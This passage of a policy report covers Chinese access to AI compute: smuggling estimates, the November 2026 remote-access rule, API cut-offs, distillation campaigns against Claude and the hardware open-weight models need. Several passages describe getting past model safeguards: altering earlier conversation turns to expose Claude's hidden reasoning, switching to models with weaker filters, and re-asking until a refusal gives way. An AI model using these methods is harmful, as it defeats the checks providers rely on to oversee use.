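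The allowance for undetected smuggling matters most, and it is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 percent of diverted compute had been detected, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. No statistics exist for chip smuggling, so it relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent).

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Sellers can advertise because selling restricted chips is legal within China, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024. For that year, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips each, and added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market.

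A computer then drew values at random from all these ranges many thousands of times and calculated the resulting totals. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the export end and about 700,000 for the Chinese end. The closeness of the two medians is somewhat reassuring, but the ranges around them are so wide (180,000 to 1.6 million for the export end) that they were almost certain to overlap.

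The list of alleged cases also depends heavily on two companies, which make up nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Supermicro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors said that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted to China, but they specifically alleged that $510 million worth reached the country. The Megaspeed figure comes from an audit in which Nvidia could not find 50,000 chips. Nvidia has since said it found substantially all of them. If that is right, the documented total falls to about 170,000. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall by less, because it already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing, and because the count of Chinese sellers doesn't depend on Megaspeed.

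Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started from the CNAS figure and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on the CNAS method. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, which shows how sensitive such estimates are to a single discovery.

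### Customs records

Trade statistics provide separate evidence, because they don't depend on anyone being caught. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, compares what Taiwan reports sending to China with what China reports receiving. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

Much of the difference has an innocent explanation. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

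Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $11 billion would buy about 620,000, nearly as many as Epoch AI's estimate for all previous years combined. This figure is probably too high, because the records don't identify the chips and some of the servers may contain products that Nvidia can legally sell in China.

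SemiAnalysis also tracks the production and destination of AI chips in its own database. Using this database, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.2 million H100s, or perhaps half as many if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other overheads. Both estimates fall within Epoch AI's range.

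Individual shipments are much easier to prove than totals, but are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, inside larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. Most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but enough to run one or do a good deal of research. For buyers on that scale, the controls have mostly made chips more expensive and less convenient to buy.

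### How much Chinese companies rent

Rented chips may add more computing power than smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's estimate for everything that Chinese companies can use comes to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
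| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects in Southeast Asia, mainly a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. It then added guesses for data centres elsewhere and for unreported rentals. It also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would answer. A second ChinaTalk analyst started instead from the compute that China's models would need for training and serving users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million.

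A total of 2.8 million would give Chinese companies access to about 14 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 5 percent. This helps explain why Chinese models trail American ones by less than the official figures would suggest. The five American hyperscalers own about 5 times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, rather than the 14 times those figures imply. With the same growth in training runs as before, the expected lag falls from 1.8 years to log 5 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.1 years, which is closer to the several months that observers report.

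ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. This delay would seriously hinder a run spread over several countries, but it matters little when all the chips are in one building, because they exchange results with each other and hardly at all with the developer in Beijing. American officials evidently think training abroad is practical, because they wrote the new rule largely to stop it.

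### Megaspeed

Megaspeed combined renting with suspected smuggling. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed is nominally Singaporean, but Grunewald reports that Alibaba lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

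In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000 missing. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that further warehouse visits had accounted for substantially all the missing chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US government had left much of the checking to Nvidia, which had sold the chips and had already made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

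The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that Huang resigned but that Nvidia's board brought him back less than two weeks later. Hours after his return on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that US authorities had been investigating the company since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that officials will normally refuse the licences, and that they cited a risk of diversion without stating that any had occurred. The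 listing can stop new purchases, but it came after Megaspeed had acquired its chips.

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In late November 2026 such a system turned up in Shanghai. Its maker, Gigabyte, said it was a sample shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed how it got to China. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

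### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November the US government extended its export controls to rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The supplier needs the licence if it knows about the intended use. A data centre that already has the chips needs one if it later takes on such customers. Officials decide each application on its merits.

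The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need one, but they must report monthly to qualify for the exemption, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

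Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they may lose access to further exports. The rule is already in force, but the government may revise it after public comments close on 19 January.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the score (TPP) that the government already uses for single chips. For a data centre, the limit applies to the combined score of all the chips serving the covered customers. At about 16,000 for each H100, it comes to

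12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

Nvidia now sells its best chips in racks of 72. A rack of Blackwell chips that score 36,000 each totals about 2.6 million, so four racks stay within the limit and five exceed it. The newer GB300 racks do 4-bit arithmetic faster and score about 4.3 million, so only two stay within the limit. The 32 racks that Indosat bought for about $100 million would total roughly seven times the limit.

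The limit is low enough to rule out frontier training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than five years for a run of 10^26 operations. They could still run a good model for many users, or support a university laboratory. A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting a little in many places, but the rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. Splitting all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate among separate sites of 750 H100s each would take nearly 1,400 sites.

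Chips used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people, don't count towards the limit. That exemption may be hard to police. ByteDance, for instance, needs many chips to choose videos for TikTok, and the same chips can train a language model at night.

### First effects and objections

Suppliers reacted well before the deadlines. Nanos and colleagues relay reports from the Korean business newspaper *Chosun Biz* that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. A broad licence requirement can evidently make banks and suppliers cautious quickly.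 It is less clear how long this caution will last, or how many Chinese customers have lost access, since existing rentals can continue until February.

Companies, industry groups and foreign governments, including American allies, had objected to earlier plans for controlling cloud services, such as the AI Diffusion Rule. When the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, critics were wary of giving officials sweeping power over a service that crosses borders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Morrison Foerster complains more specifically that the November rule contains contestable claims about whether past rentals to Chinese companies were legal. A cloud firm that thought it was obeying the law could therefore face questions about what it did in 2024. SemiAnalysis favours some restrictions on China, but Patel and colleagues warned a few days before the rule came out that badly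 designed ones would damage American interests.

The argument for keeping China dependent on American technology is stronger for rented chips than for exported ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas exported chips can't be recalled. The cloud company can also keep records of how much computing power the customer used. This gives Washington real control over a Chinese company that serves its users from rented chips, but much less over training. Once a training run has finished, the developer can copy the weights to China and keep the model after the rental ends.

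### Who would enforce it

The government has to find out who is using the chips, and sellers often don't know. A data centre in Johor may rent servers to a Singapore company that rents them to another company, whose parent is in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access and requires suppliers to investigate their customers' ownership. But a supplier that checks carefully may lose a sale to one that doesn't. Checks can also fail, as Megaspeed passed Nvidia's for years. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia will require foreign cloud firms to verify where their chips are. That could help against smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal that someone in Beijing is using a chip in Malaysia.

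The choice of countries also leaves gaps. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam and India, but neither is among the five, although the government has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States itself. They add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule controls shipments of chips to other countries, so it does little about chips that stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover remote use of those chips too, but the Senate has not passed it.

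The government's own commitment is also in some doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Agencies rarely point out that others wrote a rule they have to enforce. According to press reports, the bureau also paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch.

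### What strict enforcement could achieve

*Recursive Self-Denial*, which the American research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026, estimates that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be 6 times all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. It estimates that the ratio would be 12 if the US government enforced the rule on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences.

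A doubling of the gap implies that Chinese companies would otherwise get about half of their 2027 compute through channels that Washington could close. Closing them would set Chinese developers back by log 2 / log 4.2 ≈ 0.5 years, by the same rough calculation as before. Half a year matters a lot to a company competing for customers, but little to a government that only wants a capable model eventually. Some American developers think a delay of that length could be decisive if AI systems soon begin to build their own successors.

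The study also considers a deal in which Chinese companies rent openly from the American hyperscalers. By 2030 the results depend as much on China's factories as on American policy:

| American advantage in compute, 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Rental through American companies | 5 times | 3 times |

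Strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage if Chinese production stays weak, but adds much less if it grows fast. The case for strict enforcement therefore depends on the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory continuing to work. It also depends on whether a shortage of foreign chips would make Chinese production grow faster, as Huang argues. If it would, Washington could move from the top left of the table to the top right, where its advantage would be no larger than under the rental deal with slow Chinese growth.

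Rhodium Group thinks the government will most likely mix the two policies inconsistently, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep it from committing to either. Even the rental deal would require the government to prevent smuggling and unregulated rentals, since Chinese companies would have little reason to rent openly from Microsoft if they could get the same chips quietly from someone else.

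## Cutting off access to closed models and cloud services

Within minutes, a cloud company can cut off a customer who rents its chips, and the provider of a closed model can do the same to anyone who uses its model. Many AI products, such as customer-service chatbots and coding assistants, are ordinary software built around another company's model. When someone types a question, the product sends it through the API with a key that identifies the product maker's account. The provider's servers check the key before they run the model. If the provider has closed the account, the servers return an error and the product stops working. The product's maker can't fix it, because the weights are in the provider's data centre.

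The maker can connect the product to a different model. Most providers' APIs work in similar ways, so switching is much quicker than replacing chips, although the new model may perform worse. A cut-off therefore limits a customer only if no other provider will serve it and no open-weight model is good enough.

Providers refuse customers on several grounds, and each requires them to know something different. A provider can close an account for breaking the rules just by watching how the account behaves. Refusing a country requires knowing where a request comes from, and refusing a type of owner requires knowing who controls the customer. Refusing a use requires judging the request itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automatic filters, called classifiers, that check requests and answers as they pass and block work such as writing malware. A provider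 that doesn't release a model doesn't need to know anything about customers, but it also can't sell access to that model.

### Chinese users and Chinese-owned companies

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT or its API in China, but many developers there were using the API anyway. So in June 2024 OpenAI told developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. The Chinese AI companies Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered those developers free use of their models and help with switching. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, said its service for eligible customers in China had not changed.

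Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but Chinese companies kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons: Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and work with intelligence services, and the companies could use Claude to develop competing models. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

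Ordinary users in China are banned from using Claude but can still buy access from resellers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market whose customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Resellers open accounts in bulk under false identities and route customers' requests through servers that hide their origin. They often charge 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic, which they can afford because they use up free trial credits, split one subscription among several people, and sometimes secretly substitute a cheaper model. They also save their customers' conversations and sell them to Chinese AI developers as training data, so the ban has helped create a business that supplies Anthropic's competitors.

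### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic began restoring access after the government lifted the order at the end of the month.

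Uren thinks the order probably would have stopped Chinese companies from copying the models, but only because it stopped everyone from using them. A provider can fully enforce a ban on all users, but how well it can enforce a ban on one group depends on how much it knows about its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

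### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing software. It collects thousands of programming problems, sends them to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It throws away the answers that fail a test. Then it trains its own model (the student) to predict each token of the remaining answers, just as in ordinary language-model training. The error for each token is

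error = −log(probability the student gave to the token the teacher chose).

If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the error is 0.11. As training reduces the error, the student writes more like the teacher. Afterwards the student usually trains on its own attempts at problems, which the teacher sometimes grades.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to all the tokens it didn't choose. API customers usually see only the text, so they need more examples. The most valuable text is the reasoning that a modern model writes out before its answer, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. American developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and distillers try to get the model to reveal it.

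Distillation is a normal way for AI developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic object when competitors distill their models without permission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train the successor to R1. According to the memo, quoted in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had found "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that when a new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected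 nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | |
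| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |

SenseTime, the seventh company, bought conversations that resellers had saved. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

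The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's. Not all of this was distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. Those requests ran on Anthropic's chips instead of Moonshot's, so a company short of compute can use a closed model in place of its own chips as well as its own research.

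Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, so it stands to benefit from the accusations. It also holds the logs, so outsiders can't easily check its counts. Its figures for Alibaba have also changed. In June it told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. But Google and xAI have made similar accusations, as Mahmood told Congress in April, and companies short of compute would be unlikely to ignore such a cheap source of training data.

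The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though its web data would have included some AI-generated text. That answer does not address what Anthropic says it saw in 2026.

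People also dispute whether distillation is theft. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that it may not infringe copyright, because the law may not protect text written by an AI. Using false accounts and stolen payment cards is more clearly wrong, but it would be wrong whatever the accounts were for.

### How much distillation contributes

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation lets developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute keep up with them. In one example, DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. On graduate-level science questions, the resulting models matched others that had used several times more compute in their main training, and on a mathematics test they matched others that had used over a hundred times more. This difference suggests that a single test is a poor guide to how much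 compute distillation can replace. Olmo 3, an American open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size across several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The student model also has to be large enough. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9 percent.

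A several-fold saving would explain much of why Chinese models are so close behind. The American hyperscalers' fivefold advantage in compute implied a lag of 1.1 years. If distillation cuts the compute Chinese developers need to a third, the lag falls to log(5/3) / log 4.2 ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of the best open models, many of them Chinese, at four months in early 2026. The two figures agree partly by luck, because nobody knows whether the saving is threefold, and efficient algorithms would have the same effect.

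Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than American companies suggest. He says it mainly gives a model its first examples of how to reason in a new field. Developers then have to do a lot of further training, mostly on graded tasks, which accounts for a growing share of a model's ability. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Anthropic disagrees about how much distillation helps, saying its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

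Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had forbidden researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance's models fell well behind those of Chinese companies that do distil and have similar compute, that would suggest distillation matters a lot. But ByteDance has unusually good access to rented chips, which may offset the effect of not distilling.

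### Tighter rules on outputs

Anthropic changed its API in 2026 to protect Claude's reasoning. The API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send it back with their next request so Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers found they could get Claude to print the hidden text by altering earlier parts of a conversation. The API rejects altered conversations on the newest models. *Preserved thinking* explains that the rule first covered only accounts opened on or after 31 August, where most of the abuse was, and that it applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Some lawful developers have had to rewrite their software because they also alter conversations, for example to shorten long ones.

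The new defences reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The earlier campaigns were so large that even the remainder could be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens. One percent of that is 12 billion, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Newer and harder skills may need more, but distillers also keep the data they have already collected.

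Users can also switch to another provider. When Anthropic's filters blocked Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. One company's defences therefore do more to protect its own model than to limit the spread of hacking skills.

OpenAI has tightened its rules too. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in November that both companies had narrowed how outsiders may use their outputs to train other models. It also reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected that month, might slip to 2027, and that Moonshot might take a year or more between major models instead of six months. The US also restricted rented chips in November, so it will be hard to tell whether such delays are the first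 clear sign that the defences work or a result of the chip restrictions.

The US government could instead punish the companies directly. In April the White House promised to share information about distillation and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren considers this weak, and notes that in June the government avoided a quarrel with Beijing by dropping a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek.

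### Microsoft and the Israeli military

When a cloud company cuts off a single customer, the effect depends largely on whether other suppliers will serve that customer. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, kept recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, examined its own business records without reading the customer's files and found support for parts of the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

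By then the recordings were no longer on Microsoft's servers. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article. Its sources said the unit planned to put the data in Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft's decision ended the company's part in the surveillance, and may have delayed the unit and deprived it of some useful AI tools, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance.

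Another provider may be barred by contract from refusing service. *The Guardian* later reported that Amazon and Google had signed a contract with the Israeli government that forbids them to cut off its agencies, even if the agencies break the companies' terms of service. A large enough customer that expects a refusal can negotiate such a clause in advance.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

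In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also announced a separate delay to the company's next training run. Unlike Microsoft's refusal of one customer after harm had come to light, the release pause applies to the whole public and comes before any harm has occurred.

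Keeping a model from the general public avoids the problem of identifying customers and also prevents outsiders from distilling it. In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public at the time. Epoch AI expects that developers could make it hard for others to keep up by reserving their best models for themselves or chosen customers.

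But the pause doesn't affect Anthropic's already released models or its competitors' models. Anyone refused the new Claude can use the best model from OpenAI or Google, and Epoch AI puts open-weight models only six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If Anthropic acts alone, the pause can delay misuse by months at most. It would achieve much more if the other leading developers also waited, because open-weight developers would then have no newer models to learn from.

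### Lawful users and private power

Most people who lose access to a closed model have done nothing wrong. A chemistry student in Shanghai can't legitimately buy Claude, and in June 2026 a hospital in Ohio couldn't use Fable 5. Cutting off access is easiest to justify when the model could help someone cause a disaster and nothing similar is available elsewhere. It is much harder to justify for routine work that a Chinese model does nearly as well. In that case, the refusal mostly gives the competitor a customer, along with revenue and experience.

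Providers also can no longer monitor the people they refuse. Anthropic discovered the distillation campaigns because the requests ran on its servers, and it can block only the dangerous requests it receives. If someone switches to an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider can filter their requests. This is a reason to refuse particular uses before refusing whole groups of people, though the reason is weaker when a company uses every permitted request to train a rival model.

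Private companies make most of these decisions under terms they write themselves, and customers they refuse have little chance to appeal. Microsoft acted only after journalists published what Unit 8200 was doing. Anthropic's ownership rule treats a Singapore firm with a Chinese parent as a security risk whatever the firm does. Governments would have more legitimacy, but the June order gives little reason to expect them to judge better. A reasonable compromise would let companies act at once against fraud and dangerous requests, but require them to publish their reasons and hear appeals when they exclude a whole country or type of owner.

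## Open-weight models that run on their users' own hardware

A provider can cut off a customer only while it controls the weights. Moonshot gave up that control over its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, when it published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The company still sells access through its API, but anyone with enough hardware can now run a copy without asking Moonshot.

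Publishing a model's weights removes several dependencies. A user needs no account, so nobody checks the user's country or owner. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost access, but a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working even if Moonshot went bankrupt or Beijing ordered it to close its service. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, filter requests and ban users. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. AISI's testers rarely needed to do this. DeepSeek's open V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking again.

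Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to the model, so the company could sue a business that broke the terms, but it cannot turn off copies running on users' own hardware. The companies and governments that control chips and electricity have more power over the model than Moonshot does, because every copy needs a large machine to run.

### How much memory a copy needs

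A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights, also called parameters, fit in the memory of the chips. The memory they take up is

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8,

because a byte is 8 bits. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits, a step called quantisation, cuts the memory to a quarter and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

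Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits they take up 54 gigabytes (GB), but at 4 bits they need only

27 billion × 4 / 8 = 13.5 GB.

A model whose weights take up 13.5 GB fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers with 32 GB of memory. The remaining 18.5 GB can hold the model's working data, which grows with the length of the conversation. The card has to read all the weights for each new token and can read about 1,800 GB per second, so it can generate at most about 130 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. It draws less than 600 watts, which an ordinary household socket can supply.

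Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At 4 bits they need

2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 44 RTX 5090s, with no room left for working data. 问舟 (2026) observed in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home, that a single machine with consumer cards basically can't run the model. Even a server with eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, is too small, so a user would need two servers. At the prices sellers in mainland China were asking in October, two would cost about $1.7 million. A university, a medium-sized company or a rich criminal gang could afford that, but a hobbyist could not. The chips don't have to come from Nvidia, since Huawei has announced support for the model on its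 own systems.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic here because Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro as a mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of many small networks, called experts, and the software uses only a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis lists 896 of these experts, plus two that are always in use, for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro. The chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters but calculate with only about 104 billion of them, less than 4 percent, for each token.

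### One copy and millions of requests

The memory calculation gives the minimum memory needed to run one copy. That copy can serve many people at once, because the chips can read the weights from memory once and use them to compute the next token in many conversations. As more people use it, the chips eventually run out of arithmetic speed or working memory, and the operator needs more chips.

Processing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is about 2 × 10^11 operations. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for other businesses, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. Running all of them through Kimi K3.1 Pro, on chips working at 40 percent of peak speed, would take about 120,000 H100s, or 1.5 times the computing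 power of Huawei's Horinger campus. The real number is probably much lower, because many models are smaller and software can reuse its work on text it has already processed. Still, anyone who wants to offer an open model to the public needs a data centre and depends on whoever supplies it.

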